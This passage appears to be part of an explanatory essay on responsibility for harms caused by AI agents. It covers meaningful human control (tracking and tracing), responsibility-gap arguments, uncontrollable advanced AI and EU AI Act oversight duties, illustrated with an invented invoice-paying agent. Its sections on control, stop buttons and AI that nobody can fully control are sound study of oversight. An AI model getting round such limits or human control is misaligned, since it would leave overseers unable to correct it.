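Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the debate about free will. Many philosophers have held that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged this with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on compatibilism. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black wants this to happen and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones doesn't waver. He shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible.

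The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls the power either to do something or to refrain from it *regulative control*. Jones lacks this power. He does have *guidance control*, which depends on how he actually came to act. Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that guidance control is the kind of control that moral responsibility requires, and gave it two conditions:

- The mechanism behind the decision responds to reasons. In a broad enough range of cases, it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and lead the person to follow them.
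- The mechanism is the person's own. The person has taken responsibility for it, seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects.

Fischer applies the first condition only to the mechanism that was actually at work, Jones's own deliberation, and imagines it running without Black. With Black present, Jones would have shot Smith whatever reasons he had, and so would seem to fail the condition. If, without Black, Jones would have held fire on learning that Smith had a child in his arms, his deliberation responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia, who sees good reason to help a person in the street but cannot go outside, fails this condition. Someone acting on the effects of brainwashing fails the ownership condition. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin meets the ownership condition, because they chose to rely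 on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's story succeeds, but the dispute matters little for designers. The engineer could have done otherwise when it mattered, by adding a check on bank details, even if nobody could on the day of the theft.

The coin example shows how a person can carry out a decision through an object. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into two, *tracking* and *tracing*, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

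### The tracking condition

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity.

A system can get good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an algorithm that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. They therefore test for tracking by asking what the system would do if the relevant facts were different, a test they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

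The invoice agent fails this test. The firm pays an invoice because it owes the supplier money, so it matters who owns the bank account. But the agent would pay the same invoice even if the account belonged to someone else. It tracks whether the invoice matches an order. A matching order usually accompanies a real debt, just as the snow accompanied the wolves, so years of correct payments would have been poor evidence that the agent was tracking the firm's reasons.

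The tracking condition applies to the people and machines as a whole. A clerk who saw every change of account and phoned the supplier would make up for the software's failure to respond to such changes. In the invoice case, the clerk saw only names and amounts, so the system failed to track the firm's reasons even though it included a clerk and a working stop button.

The agent did respond to the outsider's reasons, but these do not count, because the outsider did not design, regulate or use the system, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for the relevant people among those who do. The answer would be different if the finance director had set up the agent to pay forged invoices from a relative's company. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot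 comply with the laws of war, in order to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks the commander's reasons, bad as they are, so it is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable.

How reliably a system must respond depends on what it is for. A robot that cares for patients should be more sensitive to signs of distress than one that works in a shop. Designers can change the surroundings instead of the system. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition on roads with separate lanes for automated vehicles. Similarly, the firm could restrict the invoice agent to bank accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone.

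### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to avoid it. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that many people build and use. Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who understands two things or is in a position to understand them:

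- what the system can do and what effects its use may have
- that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects

The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but leave the moral decisions to commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack proper training. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, so there is arguably a responsibility gap.

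The invoice agent could easily fail in the same way. Suppose the provider's engineer knows that the agent does not check new bank details, but assumes that every customer has staff who do. The finance director accepts responsibility for the firm's payments, but believes that the agent checks bank details, having read in a brochure that it would "verify every invoice". If the engineer told the director about the missing check, the director would then meet both requirements.

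Whether the condition holds depends on how we read "in a position to understand". If the manual mentioned the missing check on its third page, the director was in a position to know about it, even without opening the manual, so the condition holds. If only the software's code revealed it, the condition probably fails. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the account deliberately leaves open how much a person must understand, so that it can fit different kinds of system. For payments, it seems enough to know how the agent behaves and where it fails, including that it does not check bank details. The director does not need to know how the agent's model processes an invoice.

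Users also have a duty to find out whether they will be able to control a system. In an example from van den Hoven's earlier work, a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to avoid a collision. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for being unable to act later. But pilots also rely on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility may trace back to one of them who did poor work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A provider that refuses to let customers test the invoice agent on forged invoices would violate this duty.

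### Meaningful human control with and without a stop button

Controllability concerns whether someone can observe a system and change what it does. Meaningful human control concerns whether the system's behaviour reflects the right reasons and whether someone with enough understanding is responsible for it. A system can have either without the other, as four versions of the invoice case show.

| Arrangement | Can a person interrupt the payments? | Tracking | Tracing |
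|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent; the engineer knows about the missing check, but the director has no way of knowing | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Original agent; the director knows about the missing check and accepts the risk | Yes | Fails | Holds |
| No stop button; the agent pays only into accounts confirmed by phone, and the director understands this limit and takes responsibility | No | Holds | Holds |
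| The same restricted agent, after the director has left and nobody else has learned how it works | No | Holds | Fails |

The agent without a stop button is under meaningful human control in the third row but not in the fourth, because the director has left. The software has not changed, so a test of the agent's functions would not have detected the loss of control. A firm should therefore also check who still understands the agent whenever staff change.

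In the second row, the director knowingly takes a risk but does not want to pay thieves, whereas the commander with the unlawful weapon wanted the attack. The agent therefore still fails to track the director's reasons, although the director must clearly answer for the loss.

Firms still need stop buttons, because tracking only has to work in a sufficient range of cases, and forgers look for cases outside that range. If a dishonest employee "confirmed" a false account, nobody could interrupt the restricted agent's payments. Meaningful human control is the better guide to who should have prevented a loss, but the power to intervene limits the loss when prevention fails.

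### Who is responsible on this view

Anyone who designed, commissioned or used the agent can be responsible for what it did, if they understood, or could have understood, the agent and their own role in its effects. The words "at least one person" set a minimum, so several people can be responsible at once. If the provider's product manager knew that customers relied on the agent to check bank details, and left the check out to release the product sooner, that manager would be responsible alongside a director who knew the same facts. The clerk, who understood what the screen did not show and accepted the job anyway, could be responsible too.

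The condition refers to individual people, so naming "the firm" or "the IT department" is not enough. An investigator has to find out who approved the purchase, who set the agent's permissions, and what these people knew. This can take a lot of work in a large organisation, but it prevents the inquiry from ending with the clerk just because the clerk was on the duty roster.

This view could reward ignorance, since executives might avoid responsibility by never learning how their agents work. The condition "in a position to understand" partly addresses this, because it covers executives who could have learned but didn't. It may not cover an executive who tells staff not to report problems, because the information may never become available to that executive. In that case, responsibility traces back to the order not to report, much as the drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink.

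A firm also cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by appointing someone "responsible for AI". Kozlovski points out that arbitrarily naming a safety driver or a software engineer is not enough, because that person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Otherwise the firm has created a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame without having much control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing both to find a culprit after harm occurs and to prevent harm by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to act in time.

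### Four design properties

An engineer who reads that a system must respond to moral reasons still does not know what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group that includes engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, propose four more practical properties:

1. **A moral operational design domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can operate. Designers should also specify where it ought to operate. A hammer can injure people, for example, but its proper use is hitting nails.
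2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI agent need suitable pictures of the system and its context, and these pictures must fit together.
3. **Responsibility that matches control.** A person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** The AI agent's actions should connect clearly to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

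One scenario is an automated job interview. Candidates record answers on video, and an AI agent scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It has learned from the interviews and annual evaluations of the company's current employees. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who reach it. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores.

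The employer could switch this system off at any time, but the system does badly on all four properties. The employer hopes to reduce discrimination, while candidates may care about how they present themselves, and nobody has specified how the system should respect both. The employer thinks a score measures creativity, but it may measure resemblance to people the current managers like. A recruiter who sees only the final list can do little to correct it, so holding the recruiter responsible for a biased rejection would be unfair. A rejected candidate cannot point to anyone who made the decision, although somebody chose the pass mark and the training data.

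Technical limits are easier to enforce than moral ones. Geofencing can keep a drone out of an area, and flight controls on some aircraft keep the pilot within the safe range. Moral limits remain unclear because people disagree about them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not AI agents, to decide when a system may go outside its moral domain, and to be free not to use AI at all. Software can stop the invoice agent from paying into unconfirmed accounts, but if a newspaper reports that a supplier uses forced labour, a person should decide whether the firm keeps buying from it.

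### When human reasons do not settle what to do

A system can only respond properly to people's reasons if those reasons favour some course of action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. More information or a faster computer would not remove it.

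Suppose the firm is short of cash and can pay only one of two genuine invoices this week. One comes from a small supplier that may have to lay off staff if it isn't paid, and the other from a large supplier that may stop delivering goods the firm's customers need. Sensible managers could choose either, so it is unclear what the agent would have to do to track their reasons. The forged invoices don't raise this problem, because all of the firm's reasons count against paying a thief.

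Kozlovski examines three ways of deciding which reasons a system should follow, and finds that none solves the problem:

- *Only good reasons.* Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should track the reasons people ought to act on, not whatever happens to motivate them. But both invoices have good reasons behind them.
- *A moral operational design domain.* This excludes some considerations from the start, but those that remain may still not settle the choice.
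- *A proximity scale.* Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, a car lets Lucy drive because she wants to, then takes over when she fails to slow down for an obstacle. Safety is a more distant reason than her wish to drive, and under their sample rule it takes priority. Kozlovski objects that such a scale requires a common measure of reasons, which may not exist. No calculation would tell an officer the ideal punishment for a mutiny.

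The tracing condition also becomes harder to meet, especially for systems that make recommendations. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another when the reasons do not settle who should have it. Knowing that the system did not use bad reasons, such as the patients' race, may be enough to judge whether the doctor deserves blame for following the advice. But to justify the choice, the doctor needs to know which trade-offs the designers built in, because "This patient is younger" is not a sufficient answer if other facts favoured the other patient. A doctor who does not know the trade-offs also cannot tell whether the decision reflects their own values, and may be less likely to challenge it.

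Kozlovski outlines three possible solutions and leaves their development to later research. Designers could replace a vague standard with a precise one, for example by defining a "fair" order of payment as paying the oldest invoice first. People could commit to an option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang believes can create a new reason for it when the existing reasons do not settle the choice. Or the system could decline to recommend anything, though it would not be much use if it had to do this often.

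A commitment by a named person seems the best of these options for assigning responsibility. If the finance director decides that small suppliers come first, the agent has a definite priority to follow and the director can explain the choice. A precise standard gives the agent equally clear instructions, but if an engineer chooses it without telling anyone, people may mistake a value judgement for a technical detail. Having the agent decline to recommend suits rare and serious cases, such as the organ case, where a person has time to decide.

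The objection is most damaging to the hope that a machine could work out the right action from human reasons alone, which meaningful human control does not require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a system tracks them. Santoni de Sio has since argued, in a passage Kozlovski quotes, that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. The organ case supports at least the claim that they are not sufficient, because even a perfectly clear explanation does not show that anyone took responsibility for the trade-off.

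### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised conference abstract from 2026, reports two online experiments on how members of the public assign blame. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system, which decides how urgently patients need treatment, misclassifying a patient who then dies a preventable death. They then judged the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

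The first experiment had 260 participants, who read that the human was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Their ratings were almost the same whether the human was in or on the loop. Taking the human out of the loop had a very large effect on ratings of the nurse and a medium to large effect on ratings of the IT staff and the board. Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions. Participants may have been right to disregard the distinction between in and on the loop, since neither term conveys much about control, though scholars and regulators pay much attention to it.

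The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the hospital's arrangements met the tracking and tracing conditions. When they did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI system did not change significantly. The effects on the IT staff and the board were fairly small by the usual benchmarks (partial eta squared values of 0.021 and 0.034), although the abstract calls them pronounced. The experiment did not vary the two conditions separately, so the results do not show which of them mattered to people.

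People apparently blamed those higher up more without blaming the nurse any less. Participants may have focused on the person closest to the patient, so the result does not show that the nurse deserved the blame. But a hospital should not expect the public to stop blaming its nurse when bad design is proved, and an inquiry should establish what the nurse knew and could have done before it considers how much blame the board deserves.

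## Assigning responsibility when nobody had adequate control

An inquiry may find out exactly what everyone knew and could have done, and still conclude that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Some philosophers expect learning machines to make such responsibility gaps common, while others think the gaps are rare or would do little damage.

### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what a machine will do, and so passes control and responsibility to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so people who burn their house down with a candle are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

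Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, stores how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover's decision depended on data it had collected on Mars. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so some mistakes are part of how they work.

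In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a worse case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. They can also predict and control less of what the aircraft does the more it decides for itself, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the mission, but the order did not determine whom the aircraft would attack. The aircraft is the only remaining candidate for blame, but Sparrow thinks nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

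The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some of the harm that a learning system causes, its makers and users lacked that control or foresight.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias and Sparrow draw different conclusions from the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, and so must find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

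In the theft from the wholesale firm, the outsider who forged the invoices is obviously to blame, so the case is not a pure test of this argument. A second invented case has no outsider. The firm now confirms every new bank account by phone, and its agent learns from the clerk's corrections. When a supplier changes its name, the clerk tells the agent to merge the old and new records. Months later the agent merges the records of two unrelated suppliers that share a building. The firm owes one of them €40,000, and the agent pays it to the other, which has just gone bankrupt. Both accounts are genuine, so no alarm goes off, and the provider had tested the agent on hundreds of name changes without seeing this error.

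### Negligence and recklessness

Many supposed responsibility gaps disappear when we consider what people did before the harm. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks. Once it has left, she can neither control it nor predict what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is still to blame because she should have taken more care beforehand. An engineer who knew the risk was high, or who wanted someone to get hurt, is even more clearly to blame. Königs credits several other philosophers, including Sebastian Köhler and his colleagues, with the same observation. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap at all.

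This reply is an objection to step 2. The engineer could not control the vehicle on the road, but she controlled how carefully she prepared it and could have foreseen that an unprepared vehicle might hurt someone.

It deals with the original theft fairly easily. The firm let one agent both enter suppliers and pay them, and the provider left out a check on changed bank details. Neither needed to predict the particular forgery to see that its choice was careless.

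In the mistaken merger, everyone was careful. Königs challenges people who call this a responsibility gap to show that the system's autonomy is what excuses the humans. A careful manufacturer of ordinary lifts is also not to blame for a freak accident, and nobody finds that philosophically troubling.

Matthias's account of programming suggests an answer. In a conventional program, somebody would have written the rule for merging suppliers, and a second engineer could have read it and noticed that sharing a building is a bad reason to merge. A learning agent may contain no such rule, so its makers can test it but can't check for the fault by reading. Real responsibility gaps therefore seem possible, but only where people took every reasonable precaution and the fault was of a kind they could have found in an ordinary program.

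One worry about even a small responsibility gap is that people will become careless if nobody can blame them. Königs replies that a gap only opens when people have *not* been careless, so it gives them no reason to start. This is right if others can tell careful firms from careless ones, but providers have good reason to describe ordinary mistakes as unforeseeable results of machine learning. As an article on AIhub points out, explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. It therefore seems reasonable to ask providers for evidence of their precautions before accepting that there was a gap.

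### Acting jointly with a machine

Step 2 is also less convincing if the machine never really acted alone. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) distinguishes several kinds of agency. A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket has a very basic kind. A more advanced agent follows rules while an authority supervises it and can stop it. A still more advanced agent can understand criticism and defend or change what it does.

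Nyholm thinks that automated cars and military robots act under human supervision and authority, so people should treat the machines' actions as collaborations in which humans are in charge. He compares them to a bank robbery in which an adult directs a child. The adult is still guilty even though the child holds the gun and does most of the work.

Two crashes from 2016 show that we still have to choose which humans to hold responsible. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted "some responsibility". After a man died in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Yet both companies promised to improve their systems, which only they could do. According to Nyholm, people who start, supervise and manage a machine's actions can all be responsible, so a company that keeps updating its cars cannot leave all the responsibility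 to the driver.

Some philosophers accept that humans supervise these machines but deny that the two act together. Acting together seems to require something more, such as a shared intention, and an invoice agent probably shares no such thing with the clerk. These philosophers prefer to think of the agent as an instrument, like a trained dog. This makes less difference to responsibility than one might expect, because we hold people responsible for what they do with dogs as well as for what they do with accomplices.

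For the original theft, Nyholm's view points to the firm, which gave the agent its task and permissions, and to the provider, which could change its software. It explains less about the mistaken merger. A manager who supervises a good bookkeeper well is not to blame for every mistake the bookkeeper makes. Some mistakes can't be foreseen, whether the manager is working with a person or a machine.

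### Tracing responsibility to the decision to deploy

The finance director chose to let a learning agent make payments, even though nobody chose the mistaken merger. People who decide to use a system they know they cannot fully control still control that decision. Their responsibility for the harm might then trace back to it, as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. This is an objection to step 1, or at least to the assumption that people need control and foresight at the time of the harm.

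*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) considers harms that people failed to foresee through no fault of their own. In one example, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt to each person's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

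Porter treats the use of such a robot as delegation. The care home manager delegates a task to it, and the people who design it, limit it and approve it for that purpose have done so earlier. The injury is attributable to all of them, although none of them had control or knowledge at the time. Whether they also deserve blame depends on the decision to delegate. They do if they were negligent, or if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and the purpose did not justify exposing people to it. Sparing staff heavy lifting might justify a small risk of injury, but saving the manufacturer the price of a better sensor probably would not.

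Porter's two stages give a sensible result for the mistaken merger. The finance director and the provider's managers have to explain why they let a learning agent merge records and pay suppliers. They may have a good answer if the agent saves a lot of work and the firm has capped its payments at an amount it can afford to lose. That answer is weaker if the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the risk, such as a small supplier that cannot pay its staff while the firm looks for the money.

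One difficulty is luck. Suppose a hundred firms use the same agent with the same precautions, and only one suffers a mistaken merger. All hundred made the same decision, so it seems unfair to blame that firm more than the others. Nyholm reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raise this problem about the users of automated cars, and propose that all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. This proposal fits Porter's account fairly well if we hold the hundred firms equally to blame, or equally blameless, for taking the risk, and treat the loss as a separate matter.

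It is also hard to say how much decision-makers must have foreseen to be responsible. Almost anyone who installs software knows that something could go wrong, and if that were enough, they would have to answer for everything it did. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. But he argues that holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. His objection is strong against blaming the officer for the choice of target, but weaker against blaming the officer for releasing the weapon, which the officer did freely and could have refused to do. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly warning buyers of its dangers.

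### Taking on responsibility without fault

If someone can be responsible without being at fault, step 1 is false in general, not only at the time of the harm. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that this is possible, using a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child and could not have prevented it. It would still be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes them an answer, which means telling them what happened, what care he took, and that he is sorry.

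Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener notes that David Shoemaker, by contrast, does not count the driver as answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

With AI, Kiener's condition makes too many people responsible rather than too few. In one of his examples, a car crashes because an engineer's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and because the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, and both the engineer and the owner are answerable for it. In the mistaken merger, the people responsible could include the engineer who designed the learning method, the testers, the finance director, and perhaps even the clerk whose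 correction the agent learned from. Nobody has time to question them all, but choosing one at random would be unjust.

One solution is for someone to volunteer. Kiener has argued elsewhere that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm that AI causes simply by declaring that they are. He now explains this by saying that the volunteer was already answerable, and that the declaration lets others turn to that person without treating anyone unfairly. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for what military robots do. Standing matters because a finance director, unlike a clerk, can also change the agent's permissions.

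Others can also assign the duty to pay without waiting for a volunteer. A common proposal in the economics of law is to give it to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose that mergers of this kind cost each of the provider's 200 customers an average of €5,000 a year. A customer could prevent them by having a clerk check every merged record, for €3,000 a year. The provider could build one check for everybody, for €20,000 a year:

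$$\frac{€20{,}000}{200} = €100 \text{ per customer}$$

If customers bear the losses, each has a reason to spend €3,000, whereas a provider that bears them has a reason to spend €20,000 to avoid losses of €1 million, which leaves everyone better off. These numbers are invented, but a provider will often be in this position because it can fix the same fault for all its customers at once. Nobody could have calculated the cost of preventing a mistaken merger before the first one happened, but the rule can still help with unforeseen harms because a provider that expects to pay for them has a reason to look for them.

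Königs points out that making people pay for harm is easier to justify than blaming them for it. Saying that someone deserves blame for something they are not responsible for is almost a contradiction, but it may be fair to make them pay for it. Countries that impose strict liability by statute already accept this for some harms.

Even together, the four replies leave nobody to *blame* for the mistaken merger, and this may be correct. Matthias mentions a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. This would be harder to accept if someone had died. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but there is no suitable person to punish. He has nevertheless argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility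 Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older question about how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility. People who think they matter a great deal will want someone to resent, while people who care more about explanations and compensation can get both without having anyone to blame.

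### AI that nobody can fully control

So far, we have been able to assume that precautions work reasonably well. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never be able to fully control advanced AI. Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed mathematical impossibility results and concluded that some of them rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security.

A proof that no method can control every possible AI system leaves open whether a firm can control a particular one, such as an agent that pays invoices. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, but programmers regularly show that particular programs stop.

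Responsibility does not require full control. Drivers do not fully control their cars on ice, and surgeons do not fully control how a patient's body reacts. Nyholm imagines someone using a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, so that they can neither predict nor control what it will do. If they knew this and switched it on, they are clearly responsible for the harm. To be responsible for taking a risk, people need a fair idea of how large it is and a real chance to reduce or refuse it. Matthias objects that statistics are no use here, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not guarantee that this one will, but responsibility for taking a risk does not depend on having a guarantee.

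The wholesale firm has partial control of this kind. It cannot rule out false payments by the agent, but if the bank enforces a limit of €50,000 a day, the firm can be fairly sure that it won't lose more than that in a day. The firm is responsible for choosing that limit, even if it cannot predict any of the agent's mistakes.

Uncontrollability does not excuse deployers, and if anything it makes their position worse. Someone who believes that an AI system is uncontrollable can hardly claim to be surprised when it acts outside their control. A deployer who had good reason to trust the system has a better excuse. A developer that warns the public about uncontrollable AI and then releases a system that nobody can limit cannot use that excuse.

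Whether a lack of adequate control makes deployment wrong depends on how bad the harm could get and who would suffer it. A firm may risk €50,000 of its own money on an agent it cannot adequately control. If an agent could get around every limit, nobody would have even partial control over it. If the harm could also be deadly or irreversible, the purpose would need to be extraordinarily good to justify the risk, and in most such cases the right decision would be not to deploy the agent.

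Sparrow condemns autonomous weapons because he thinks that killing people when nobody can be responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs replies that governments can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, Königs has the better argument. But monuments don't tell grieving relatives why someone died, which they usually want to know. A government that uses such weapons should at least be able to tell them who approved the attack and on what grounds.

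### Holding the AI system responsible

Most participants in this debate accept step 3. The best case against it begins with the abilities of responsible people, who can understand reasons and criticism, and defend their conduct or change it. Nyholm's most advanced kind of agency consists of these abilities. If they are what matters, it should make no difference in principle whether a brain or a computer provides them. An AI agent can already write a fluent defence of merging records wrongly and merge them differently next time, although it is doubtful whether this amounts to understanding the criticism.

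Porter suggests that an artificial delegate might share responsibility with the people who delegated the task to it, as human delegates sometimes do. Porter does not think any system qualified in 2021. But an adaptive system that operated among people might learn to act out of genuine concern for others, and Porter thinks this would be enough for a minimal share of moral responsibility.

Sparrow sets a much higher standard. A machine can be responsible only if it is fitting to punish it, so it must be able to suffer. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of these would be a punishment if the robot did not suffer from them. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if we punished the wrong robot, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but Sparrow notes that if a robot met this standard, we should mourn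 its death as we would a soldier's.

Responsibility may not depend so heavily on punishment. Kiener, for instance, holds that a responsible person mainly owes an answer. But Sparrow seems right that something is missing when an invoice agent apologises, because the agent loses nothing by apologising and the firm can have it write as many more apologies as it likes.

A further, practical objection comes from Porter and colleagues, who warn that people and companies could avoid their own moral responsibility by saying it has passed to AI systems. A company that says "The agent made the decision, and we have retrained it" can sound accountable without saying who let the agent make the decision.

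In theory, holding an AI system responsible would not have to make anyone else less responsible. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not a pie in which each extra person leaves a smaller slice for the others. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, neither is less guilty because of the other. By the same reasoning, a finance director would be just as responsible for a reckless deployment if the agent were responsible too. Companies would still be tempted to blame the agent first, because it cannot resign, go to prison or sue them. It also has no money, so even if everyone agreed that it was responsible for the mistaken merger, the firm and the provider would still be arguing over who should pay the €40,000.

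## Finding who is liable under AI and product law

The supplier whose €40,000 went to the wrong company has the simplest claim. It delivered goods under a contract, so the firm still owes it the money, whatever caused the two records to merge. Control matters when the firm tries to recover the €40,000 from the provider, or when an AI system injures someone who has no contract with any of the companies behind it. In those cases, European and American law often place duties on whoever could have changed the system or how people used it.

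### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, but only for *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of products, such as lifts, that EU safety law already covers. Others are standalone systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a scenario in which interview software gives employers an unexplained list of successful candidates. This software is high-risk because it concerns employment. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The four intervention functions in the draft standard prEN 18229-3 match this list.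 A bare list of names would probably breach Article 14, because a recruiter cannot interpret a score without knowing what it measures.

The provider may build these safeguards into the software or specify them for the deployer to put in place. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This awareness is a modest safeguard, since people in experiments miss many errors even after being warned that the automatic checks are incomplete.

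Under Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), an employer that deploys a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to reinstate a candidate lacks the authority, so the employer is in breach even if the software is flawless. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. It remains free to organise its own staff, so it cannot blame the provider if it assigns oversight to an untrained intern.

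The provider therefore has to supply a system that can be controlled, and the deployer has to assign someone who is able to control it. Neither can make up for the other's failure, because even a trained recruiter cannot override software that has no override function, and the function does not help if no one is allowed to use it.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, so if the wholesale firm started using its invoice agent's logs to rate clerks for promotion, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet Article 14 itself. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system.

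None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Commentaries from before July 2026 may be out of date, and can be checked against Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act.

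### Why a breach of the AI Act does not settle compensation

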